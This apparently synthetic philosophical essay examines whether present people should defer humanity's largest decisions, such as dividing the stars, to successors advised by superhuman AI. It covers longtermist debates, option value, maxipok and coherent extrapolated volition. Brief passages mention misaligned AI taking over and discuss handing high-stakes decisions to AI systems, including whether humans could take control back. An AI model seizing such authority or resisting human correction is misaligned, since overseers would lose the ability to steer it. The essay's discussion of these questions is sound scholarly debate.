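# Leaving humanity's largest decisions to later people with superhuman AI advisers

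## The argument for leaving decisions to better-advised successors

Some philosophers hold that people alive today should leave humanity's largest decisions to successors who will have superhuman AI to advise them. One such decision is who may settle other star systems. Nobody can send a settlement to another star yet, but governments could fix the rules early. They could divide the stars by population or by wealth, or let whoever launches first keep what they reach. They could also agree to ban such launches for now and leave the division to later people who know more. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper in moral philosophy, lists an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space among the ways to postpone an irreversible choice.

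Waiting is attractive when the decision is how to settle space. The Milky Way alone has about a hundred billion stars, and nobody can catch a probe that left at close to the speed of light, so nobody can undo a bad launch. The people who would draft the rules today disagree about much of what the rules depend on, including whether digital minds have rights and whether a larger population is better. The stars will still be there for a later generation, which might have AI that reasons about ethics better than any living philosopher and can forecast how each scheme would turn out.

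Put generally, the argument runs:

1. Some decisions that people will face in the coming decades are very large and hard to reverse.
2. Later people will judge these decisions better, because AI will give them more knowledge, better forecasts and better moral reasoning.
3. Those people will be in a position to decide, and willing to use what they have learned.
4. Waiting for them costs little.
5. So people now should mainly survive, keep options open and leave the choice to their successors.

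Deferral means leaving a decision to later people in the expectation that they will decide it better. This requires that those people exist, so even committed advocates of deferral want people today to deal with threats to humanity's survival.

Premise 1 concerns lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several examples of what could be locked in once very capable AI exists: a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the allocation of resources in space. The worst cases are existential catastrophes. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for instance under a global totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes. Lock-in can also be much milder. For example, a mediocre constitution could govern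 the solar system for a billion years.

Premise 2 depends on superintelligence, which the philosopher William MacAskill defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as AI that far exceeds the best humans across all domains. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to such systems.) The AI also has to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. Alignment does not guarantee wisdom, though, because an aligned system serving a vain ruler would pursue vain ends with great skill. Premise 3 therefore needs its own argument. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who learns what is morally valuable and does not care, or who avoids learning it for fear of changing his mind.

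Moral realists and antirealists also disagree about what "better moral reasoning" could achieve. Realists hold that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and antirealists deny this. If realism is right, successors could discover those truths somewhat as astronomers discovered the age of the universe, and it would matter little who they were as long as they were competent and acted on what they found. If antirealism is right, reflection can still correct factual errors and contradictions, but successors who began with different attitudes could reason flawlessly to conclusions that nobody alive today would accept after any amount of thought. An antirealist therefore has more reason to care who the successors are and how they acquired their values.

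Premise 4 concerns how much it is worth giving up to let later people decide. Option value is the extra expected value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, instead of committing now. MacAskill (2020) gives an example in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* Suppose you have a 60% chance of using some resource rightly, which is worth 1 unit, and get nothing if you use it wrongly. Somebody in the future has an 80% chance, so it is worth giving up as much as 0.2 units to pass the resource on. This calculation assumes that the later person receives the resource and acts on her best judgement, so a modest doubt about premise 3 can cancel the advantage. If there is only a 75% chance that she does both, and nothing is gained otherwise, passing the resource on has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 units, the same as using it now.

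### Patient and urgent longtermists

The argument grew out of a dispute among longtermists, people particularly concerned with how the very long-run future goes. The dispute took place largely within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It began with the question of whether donors should give now or invest their money for later people who will know better what to do with it.

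Patient longtermists leaned towards investing. *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described Benjamin Franklin as a forerunner and said a patient person today would research future priorities, build a lasting movement, save money and acquire useful skills. Few people were purely patient, and those who took the view seriously still wanted to spend something on existential risk immediately.

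MacAskill argued that if civilisation may last for billions of years, a delay of a few centuries forfeits only a tiny part of the future. Meanwhile, a fund that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return beats world economic growth by one percentage point, its share of the economy grows sevenfold over the same period. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), the economist Philip Trammell modelled funders who pay for the same public goods but differ in patience. In his simplest settings, the less patient funders do all the early spending and leave the later spending to the more patient. The less patient also gain a first-mover advantage. A country that held back its probes while a rival launched would face a cruder version of the disadvantage that patient funders face.

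Urgent longtermists reply that the present is unusually decisive. The idea takes its name from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill identified two views of history that support it. According to the "time of perils" view, humanity can now destroy itself but is not yet wise enough, or spread across enough planets, to be safe. The philosopher Toby Ord, who defends a version of this view, estimated existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence. According to the "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the arrival of greater-than-human AI will fix the course of everything afterwards. If either view is right, a fund that matures in 2220 will be too late to help.

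MacAskill thought the hinge claim improbable. He defined the "influentialness" of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, and asked how likely it is that people now are among the most influential who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that a given person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising the second figure to one in ten takes evidence that favours the claim by a factor of ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches conventional significance supplies a factor of about three, and the case for the hinge rests on informal arguments.

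MacAskill also argued from the historical record. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than European Christian men. He would have done better to leave his money to people today than to spend it on what he thought were good causes. Knowledge and moral understanding have kept improving since 1920, and since 1970. MacAskill expected the trend to continue, and listed AI among the reasons future people would be better informed than today's most brilliant minds. Premise 2 applies the same argument to a shorter period.

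In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) found neither argument persuasive. He pointed out that the tiny prior depends on assuming that humanity survives to fill the galaxy, while people who believe in the hinge do so because they fear that it will not. If we assume only that the expected future population is enormous, the prior can be much higher. If N is the number of people, in millions, who live now or will live later, the prior chance of being in the top million is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. A 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure. To raise that to one in ten, evidence would still have to favour the hinge claim by a factor of several thousand, which is demanding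 but far less than ten million.

Mogensen's objection to the historical argument seems to me-too narrow a worry at first, but it bears directly on deferral.

MacAskill compared what people could achieve by spending in the past with what they can achieve by spending now. A donor today instead chooses between spending and investing, and the returns to both may have risen together. Mogensen also doubted that anyone had drawn a clear line between the two. Deferring decisions is similarly hard to classify. A treaty that keeps the stars unclaimed is both a way of acting and a way of waiting, because it takes diplomatic effort now but does good only through what other people choose later.

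MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours that he had changed his view on AI timelines and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In *Viatopia* he calls the transition to superintelligence "the most consequential period in human history" and says that it is beginning now. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier view of the hinge. He still favours waiting, but for years rather than centuries. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the burst of very rapid AI progress that they expect, and not before it. By then, investments might have returned 10 to 100 times their value, and AI workers would let organisations grow without a shortage of staff. They thought the case was much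 weaker for small donors.

The funding platform Manifund disagreed in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give away 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029; Manifund preferred 30–50%. It argued that many future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will multiply too, and a donor who waits may end up with more money but a smaller share of the total. New charities also need time to find out what works. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the same piece, said that by the time the money arrives, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful. One reader attributed the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, which makes it worth saving resources to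 influence which one occurs.

Decisions about spending money are also the easiest to postpone, because the money earns a return in the meantime. Postponing space settlement with a ban brings no such return, and the ban can lapse.

### Three possible recipients

"Later people" could mean actual successors, an idealised version of people now, or AI systems, and the argument's premises are not equally plausible for all three.

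The actual successors will be whoever holds power when humanity decides what to do with the stars, which might be a world assembly with excellent advisers or the owners of one AI company. They will have their own interests in the outcome, and good advice may reach only some of them. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the possibility that only a small elite will have access to superintelligent strategic advice. Premise 3 is most vulnerable to these problems.

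Idealised versions of present people are hypothetical people who know more and have thought for longer than people now. By definition, they know the relevant facts. But because they do not exist, somebody, probably with the help of an AI system, has to work out what they would choose, and real people have to accept the answer.

In a handoff, people give AI systems the authority to make high-stakes decisions instead of asking them for advice. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving most such decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, after people have aligned and tested them. A handoff removes the risk that a human decision-maker will refuse to listen to the AIs, but that person might also have noticed a mistake. This raises the question of whether people should be able to take control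 back, which Adelstein discusses in Forethought's *Should We Hand Off the Most Important Decisions to AI?*

People can easily confuse the different groups who might inherit these decisions. Perhaps fully informed people would divide the stars fairly, but the owners of the first probes may not.

Proposals for deferral depend on different premises. The advice to prevent extinction first and leave the rest to the survivors needs premise 3, since survivors have to be free and willing to choose well. Coherent extrapolated volition, the idea of acting on what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more, thought faster and had matured together, depends mainly on premise 2 and on somebody's ability to work out what people would want. The long reflection is a safe and stable period for settling what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. It depends on premise 4, as does delaying space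 settlement, because both require that waiting does little harm. Viatopia, MacAskill's name for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, is meant to create the conditions that premise 3 assumes. The record of AI advisers so far is evidence about premise 2, while premise 3 depends on whether people with superhuman advice would agree and act on it. Handing decisions to AI removes the need in premise 3 for humans to listen to advice, but relies more heavily on premise 2. Premise 4 fails for any decision that must be made before the good advice arrives, such as who will control the first superintelligence.

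## Preventing extinction first and letting successors decide the rest

The simplest form of deferral is to keep humanity alive and leave the other large questions to people who come later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if people are profoundly unsure about their ultimate aims, they should preserve and ideally improve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it, which requires preventing existential catastrophes. MacAskill similarly argued in 2014 that a humanity that survives can still shrink or let itself die out later if that turns out to be best, whereas extinction can't be reversed.

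This option value argument matters mainly to people who doubt that the future will be good, since anyone confident that it will be already has a reason to prevent extinction. A pessimist might fear that humanity will spread wild animals across thousands of planets, where most will die young and in pain, or build digital minds that suffer as they work. According to the argument, even the pessimist should want humanity to survive, because better-informed descendants can find out whether these fears are justified and stay on Earth if they are.

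*Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (Rozendal, 2019) sets out the conditions under which an asset has high option value. Its owner must be unsure whether she will need it, unable to get it back once it is gone, and able to act on what she learns. Civilisation seems to meet the first two conditions. The third, which is easy to miss, requires people to be both able and motivated to change course, and Rozendal thought the argument was weakest here.

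Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that successors could have better values than people today, understand better what space settlement would be like, or be more willing and able to act on moral reasons. To refrain from settling space, though, they would have to be good enough in all three respects, so a small improvement on today's standards would not prevent it. They might have to resist strong economic incentives to expand, and in a world with many independent powers, they would also have to make sure that no power launched.

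### A numerical model

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose there are two moral views about expansion into space. On the first, which has a probability of 0.6, expansion is worth +100. On the second, which has a probability of 0.4, it is worth −100. Extinction is worth 0.

| What happens if humanity survives | First view (0.6) | Second view (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
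| People expand regardless | +100 | −100 | 20 |
| Perfect deliberators decide | +100 | 0 | 60 |
| Expansion is uncontrolled | +50 | −150 | −30 |

Perfect deliberators find out which view is right and expand only if expansion is good. They get 0.6 × 100 = 60, compared with 20 for people who expand regardless, so the option not to expand is worth 40.

Expansion is uncontrolled when nobody steers it by moral reasoning, perhaps because companies are racing each other for resources or a misaligned AI has taken over. Uncontrolled expansion produces less good and more bad, and its expected value is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 150 = −30.

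Let q be the probability that deliberators are in control, given that humanity survives. Survival is then worth 60q − 30(1 − q), or 90q − 30, which is zero when q is one third. If q is 0.3, survival is worth −3, so someone with these views would have no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-run future. If q is 0.4, survival is worth 6, a gain of 9 units.

The break-even q is higher if the deliberators are imperfect. If they misjudge the moral question 10% of the time, on either view, their decisions are worth 50 instead of 60, and the break-even q rises from 0.33 to 0.375.

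The model can also be used to compare raising the chance of survival with raising q. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and q is 0.5, the whole future is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.15, while raising q by one point adds 0.81, more than five times as much. Preventing extinction is the better use of resources if raising survival by a point takes less than a fifth of the resources needed to raise q by a point. But somebody has to make that comparison today, and it requires an opinion about how to raise q, which is one of the questions the plan was supposed to leave to the survivors.

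### The option may go unused

Several writers have argued that low values of q defeat the option value argument. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* addresses people whose main concern is to prevent bad outcomes, such as suffering on a cosmic scale. If they work only on preventing extinction, they rely on their descendants to prevent the suffering. Careful, altruistic descendants who are willing to change course would do so, but where descendants have these qualities, most of the bad futures will already have been avoided. Gloor expected most future suffering to come from events that accidentally pass a point of no return and leave compassionate people without control, so nobody could use the option.

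Brauner and Grosse-Holz agreed, and gave their own example with made-up numbers. In it, the future is equally likely to belong to good or indifferent actors, and ideal reflection is equally likely to lead to a "balanced" morality or one focused on preventing harm. With indifferent actors, space settlement is worth −5 on the balanced view and −100 on the harm-focused one. With good actors, it is worth 100 on the balanced view and −10 on the harm-focused one. Option value leaves the −100 unchanged and raises only the −10, which becomes 0 because good actors who reach the harm-focused view would not settle space. If the four cases are equally likely, their average rises from −3.75 to −1.25.

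In a fuller model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of the future between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and found that option value added 0.07. That figure covers only the option of not settling space. Successors could also choose how to settle it, for instance by leaving animals behind, but they counted that benefit elsewhere in their analysis.

A 2023 forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, collected these objections and asked why a dystopia would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and coordinate to end it. It also quoted Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on risks of extreme suffering. He pointed out that if settlers leave before humanity has finished reflecting, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral priority afterwards. In that case, even people who would have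 used the option well would lose it.

The objection holds for the worst futures, but the better ones still have some option value. Kind people can be badly mistaken about facts. They might plan to fill new planets with wildlife because they love nature, then change their minds when they learn what life is like for most of the animals. Gloor accepted that there would still be some harm to reduce even after long reflection, and that descendants might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. He thought this made preventing extinction a good deal more important, though not overwhelmingly so.

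One reader of the forum post complained that its title would lead people to think that keeping options open never works. The post's objection applies to preventing extinction in the hope that survivors will choose well. It has much less force against, say, a treaty that delays launches until people have had time to deliberate, because such a treaty could make them more likely to choose well. Another reader went further than the post and doubted that reflective humans would choose well, since many people endorse harsh retribution or would accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits.

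### Reasons to prefer survival anyway

Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that option value was small, but they still concluded that preventing extinction was good in expectation. Their main reason was that some future agents are likely to want roughly what people today would want after ideal reflection, while very few are likely to want the exact opposite, because there are so many other things to want. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, for example, has no particular wish to make anyone miserable. So future agents would deliberately use far more resources to create value than to create harm, and the good futures would contain more value than the bad ones contain harm.

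Anyone who accepts this will think −30 is too pessimistic for uncontrolled expansion. If the right figure is 0, survival is worth 60q, which is positive whenever q is above zero. But indifferent people can do great harm as a side effect of getting what they want. Factory farmers, for example, want cheap meat and have no wish for animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz were unsure how large such side effects would be. When they extrapolated from the present world, settling space came out as good if they weighted each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, but bad if they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight.

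Brauner and Grosse-Holz also questioned the assumption that extinction has zero value. If humans die out, another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or extraterrestrials might reach the same stars. They expected such settlers to be worse than humans by human standards. A pessimist, who thinks human expansion would be bad overall, should therefore dislike extinction more. But if the probability that others would replace humanity is p, and their expansion would be x times as bad as human expansion, the pessimist should prefer human survival only if x is greater than 1/p. With a 20% chance of replacement, the others' expansion would have to be more than five times as bad. They would probably also arrive millions of years later and reach fewer stars, so they would have to be even worse to make up for the difference.

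Misaligned AI is different because it could kill everyone and then settle space itself, perhaps creating huge numbers of digital minds for its own purposes. Preventing this changes who controls the expansion, so in the model it raises q. Gloor therefore thought work on AI alignment was probably good even by the standards of people focused on preventing harm. But he worried about near misses. An AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible, but has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, might produce more suffering than one with a random goal.

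The universe may also already contain a great deal of suffering that humans could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate using figures they called wild guesses. They put a 20% probability on there being things out there that people would care about on reflection, and assumed that altruists would then use 25% of their resources to reduce the harm. They also assumed that altruists would have 40 times the resources of people who want to cause harm. On these figures, humanity would relieve twice as much harm as it created. If altruists had only 20 times the resources, the two amounts would be equal, and below that humanity would do more harm than good, if preventing harm is all that counts.

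Their last argument concerned side effects. Most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, who might rebuild with worse values or develop AI in an arms race. Work to prevent extinction also makes these lesser disasters less likely and often improves international cooperation. By a rough estimate, preventing lesser disasters was worth about half as much in the long run as preventing extinction. Gloor was less convinced. He estimated that 80–93% of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay space settlement, so preventing them all would make settlement 10–20% more likely. From a purely harm-focused perspective, he tentatively judged that the gains in stability did not make up for the added risk. He still supported preventing extinction as part of a fair compromise with people who have other values, and said that harm-focused altruists should look for more cooperative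 ways to reduce suffering.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the two sides add up good and bad lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treated each additional happy being as a good that can outweigh suffering elsewhere. This leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If happiness and suffering simply add up, a world of very happy people with no suffering is worse than a world where even more people live in agony, as long as the second world also has a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living.

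Some people find this so implausible that they deny that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. On their view, a future with trillions of wonderful lives and billions of unbearable ones is bad, even if wise and well-meaning people control it. This view is also hard to accept, because its strictest form implies that it would be better to give up any number of wonderful lives than to allow one case of extreme suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledged that someone whose moral views are settled, unusual and strongly focused on harm would find most work against extinction "somewhat unexciting or neutral".

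Doubts about whether the far future will be good can also weaken the case for preventing extinction first. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, noted that well-known estimates assume people will on average have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years, although forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades. He found that if people have no idea whether the far future will be good, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

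Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* argues that it also matters which catastrophe people prevent. An asteroid could hit any civilisation, so the need to deflect one is no evidence of what the rescued people are like. If humanity would have destroyed itself in a war without outside efforts to stop it, that is some evidence that people are violent by nature and will fight again. In the model, q might be 0.5 in a world saved from an asteroid and 0.3 in a world saved from war, making survival worth 15 in the first and −3 in the second. Readers replied that nuclear wars can start by accident, and that a decision to launch may reflect the situation more than human nature. Trammell agreed about accidents, and said there might not be much difference between deflecting asteroids and the work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which tries to prevent nuclear war.

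### Is avoiding existential catastrophe enough?

Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include permanent tyranny and an AI takeover as well as extinction, so following maxipok would mean working against many of the futures that worry Gloor. If that work succeeded, successors could settle everything else.

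MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If the value of a catastrophe is set at zero, an action that changes P₀ to P₁ and K₀ to K₁ produces a gain of

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely. The second is the benefit of making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok is good advice only if the second term hardly matters when the stakes are highest.

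MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone, and that the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would eliminate the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100 units, the government gains 1 unit by preventing extinction and loses 5 by making the future worse. Maxipok still recommends the government. Because the percentages are stipulated, the case shows that the rule can go wrong, but not how often. The case is also awkward for deferral, because the survivors would have fewer moral ideas to choose from and less freedom to act on them.

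Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, traces the rule to an implicit assumption that futures are either very good or very bad, with almost nothing in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it were true, the only thing worth doing for the long run would be to make a very good future more likely.

Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would eventually reach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi interpret this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible will go on to achieve 90%. This would make deferral very easy, since almost any decent group of survivors would be good enough. Their counterexample is the hypothetical dictator from the previous section, who ignores or avoids moral knowledge.

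A more sophisticated defence is that people rich enough to own galaxies might spend nearly everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only a little. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing, but someone who wants to help others can always help more of them. MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires are also hard to satisfy. Some people may want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems, and if many people each want to be the richest, their competition has no natural end. People who do spend their fortunes on moral causes may also choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

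Dichotomy might also be true if there were a limit to how good the future could be. Many people would find it absurd to give up a world of a hundred billion happy people, living in peace and freedom on a restored Earth, for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If that world is close to the best possible, most futures without a catastrophe may be too. But there seems to be no matching limit to how bad the future could be, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, even a minuscule chance that someone turns all of these systems into hells outweighs everything good that could happen. The theory then favours extinction, so it can't be used to defend maxipok.

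A defender could instead claim that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, making every future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests the best experiences might be far beyond ordinary ones. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Three days is less than a thousandth of ten years, so this preference counts against a thousandfold difference.

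Even if the difference is that large, different groups may end up with different parts of space. If one group owns 30% of the stars and uses them in the best way, the future has roughly 30% of its possible value. Slightly increasing that group's share would make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. This is the paper's strongest argument because it doesn't depend on a view about which morality is correct, only on people with different values each keeping some of the resources, as they always have.

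MacAskill and Assadi add that people should be uncertain about all of this. Averaging a forecast in which futures fall into two groups with one in which they are spread out gives one that is at least partly spread out. They acknowledge that Dichotomy could still dominate the average if the best futures were vastly better under Dichotomy. But the same reasoning would favour ever more extreme theories about how good the best futures could be, however unlikely.

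Defenders of maxipok can also argue that the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually disappear. Empires fall and ideologies fade, so perhaps no constitution written this century will matter in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi answer that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it forever. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Also, if only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, the right rule would be to keep some civilisation going, whoever ran it. An AI civilisation that had replaced humanity would satisfy that rule, so the rule would give no reason to work on AI alignment, which many followers of maxipok consider their highest priority.

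MacAskill and Assadi recommend replacing maxipok with work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The rights of digital beings and the governance of space might qualify. However, people may not know how to improve the outcome of such an event. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that preventing extinction had a practical advantage because people know of specific risks this century and have reasonably good ideas for reducing them. It can also require fewer judgments about values, since a government can stockpile vaccines without knowing what its descendants ought to value, whereas drafting a permanent charter for digital minds requires taking a position on what those minds are owed.

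## Coherent extrapolated volition: deferring to an idealised humanity

Anyone who drafts a permanent charter for digital minds today has to decide what those minds are owed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed leaving such questions to a superintelligence. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the answer. Yudkowsky reasoned that if programmers ever learned to give a superintelligence any goal they liked, they would have to choose one, and that a list of moral principles would preserve their own mistakes for good. A list by the ancient Greeks, for example, might have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle.

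Yudkowsky explained the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him.

Learning about box B would change almost nothing else about Fred, so this case is easy. Yudkowsky then supposed that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asked what Fred would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education before he had a view, and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. By the end he might have given up most of the beliefs he started with. Deciding what to do with the stars is much more like deciding on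 the code than like choosing a box.

### How the extrapolation would work

The AI would start with everyone alive at the time. It would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed, then work out how that person's wishes would change under four kinds of improvement.

1. People know more. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
2. They think faster, or for longer. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
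3. They become more like the people they wish they were, which takes self-knowledge. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, when really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count it as part of what Fred wants.
4. They grow up together. People form their values by living and arguing with others, and Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person somebody would become alone in a padded cell.

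Some results would deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky called a result *distant* if it would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. It has a lot of *spread* if the AI can't predict what she would want, and it is *muddled* if her wishes contradict each other, as when she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't.

Next, the AI would look for wishes that many people share, taking into account how strong and clear those wishes are. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also wanted it to be easier to block something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but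 it might not justify filling people's lives with it.

The AI leaves people alone where their wishes do not cohere. Yudkowsky illustrates this in a later account written for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should not interfere with those. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

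Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days of writing it. He worried that strict rules about agreement would make it too hard for people to escape the programmers' first choices. So he came to see CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want next. They might want a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He guessed that they would ask for "emergency first aid" and a few background rules, and keep the other decisions for themselves.

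The Arbital article recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated goals, and perhaps only as the goal of a project's second AI. The first should do some limited job that removes the immediate danger. An AI running CEV would have an open-ended task, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define, so programmers would first need an AI that reliably understands what they mean. Real people will therefore be in control between the first powerful AI and one that can run the extrapolation, and the plan depends on them keeping their promise to include everyone else.

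### Indirect normativity and epistemic deference

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classed CEV as a form of indirect normativity. Pablo, in *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. According to the summary in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), indirect normativity is one of four ways Bostrom distinguished to give an AI acceptable motives. In the other three, programmers write the goals or rules themselves, keep the AI's ambitions modest, or start with a mind that already has decent motives and make it more intelligent.

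One reason to do so is what Bostrom called the principle of epistemic deference. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so people should defer to it whenever feasible. The principle itself covers only beliefs. A moral realist could extend it to ethics and tell the AI to do whatever is right, but an antirealist would first have to say whose attitudes the AI should consult.

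CEV offers something to both sides of a disagreement over whether some moral argument would persuade any human who heard it with an open mind. If there is such an argument, the extrapolated people would hear it and be persuaded. If there isn't, the AI still has a definite question to work on. The Arbital article compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his preferred figure into an AI, but they could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence.

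Yudkowsky hoped that rival groups could agree on CEV. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, asking what advice they would give an atheist writing a superintelligence. Telling the atheist to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They might instead tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice. Each side could accept the procedure while expecting it to prove them right, though they might no longer agree once they saw the result.

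### Older theories of the informed self

Philosophers had been idealising people's desires for more than a century before CEV. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2012), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, traced the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later offered their own versions of this "full-information" approach.

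In the simple version, full information can remove a desire that the ordinary person has good reason to have. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want her *ordinary* self to want. Connie Rosati named such accounts ideal advisor theories. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952 instead appeals to the reactions of one informed and impartial observer, rather than to an improved version of each person.

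The same distinction helps answer one objection to CEV. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that knowledge destroys many of the things people value, because nobody wants to learn what they already know. A reader replied that CEV asks the wiser self what the present self should want, and that people often recommend films they don't want to see again.

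David Sobel raised four more serious objections to full-information theories in 1994. First, a person's informed views would change over her life, so she has many ideal advisers, and they may disagree. The second and third objections assume that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may impair her judgement of others. An adviser would have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life among hundreds of others is unlike living it, so she might still misjudge it, and the process might drive her mad. Fourth, an adviser used to near-perfection might see an ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person she advises would be better off dead.

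Rosati doubted that a single adviser could exist. Appreciating what a life is like for the person living it requires much of that person's temperament and concerns, and nobody can combine the temperaments of a hermit and a politician. An adviser who managed it might have changed so much that the original person would have no particular reason to listen to her.

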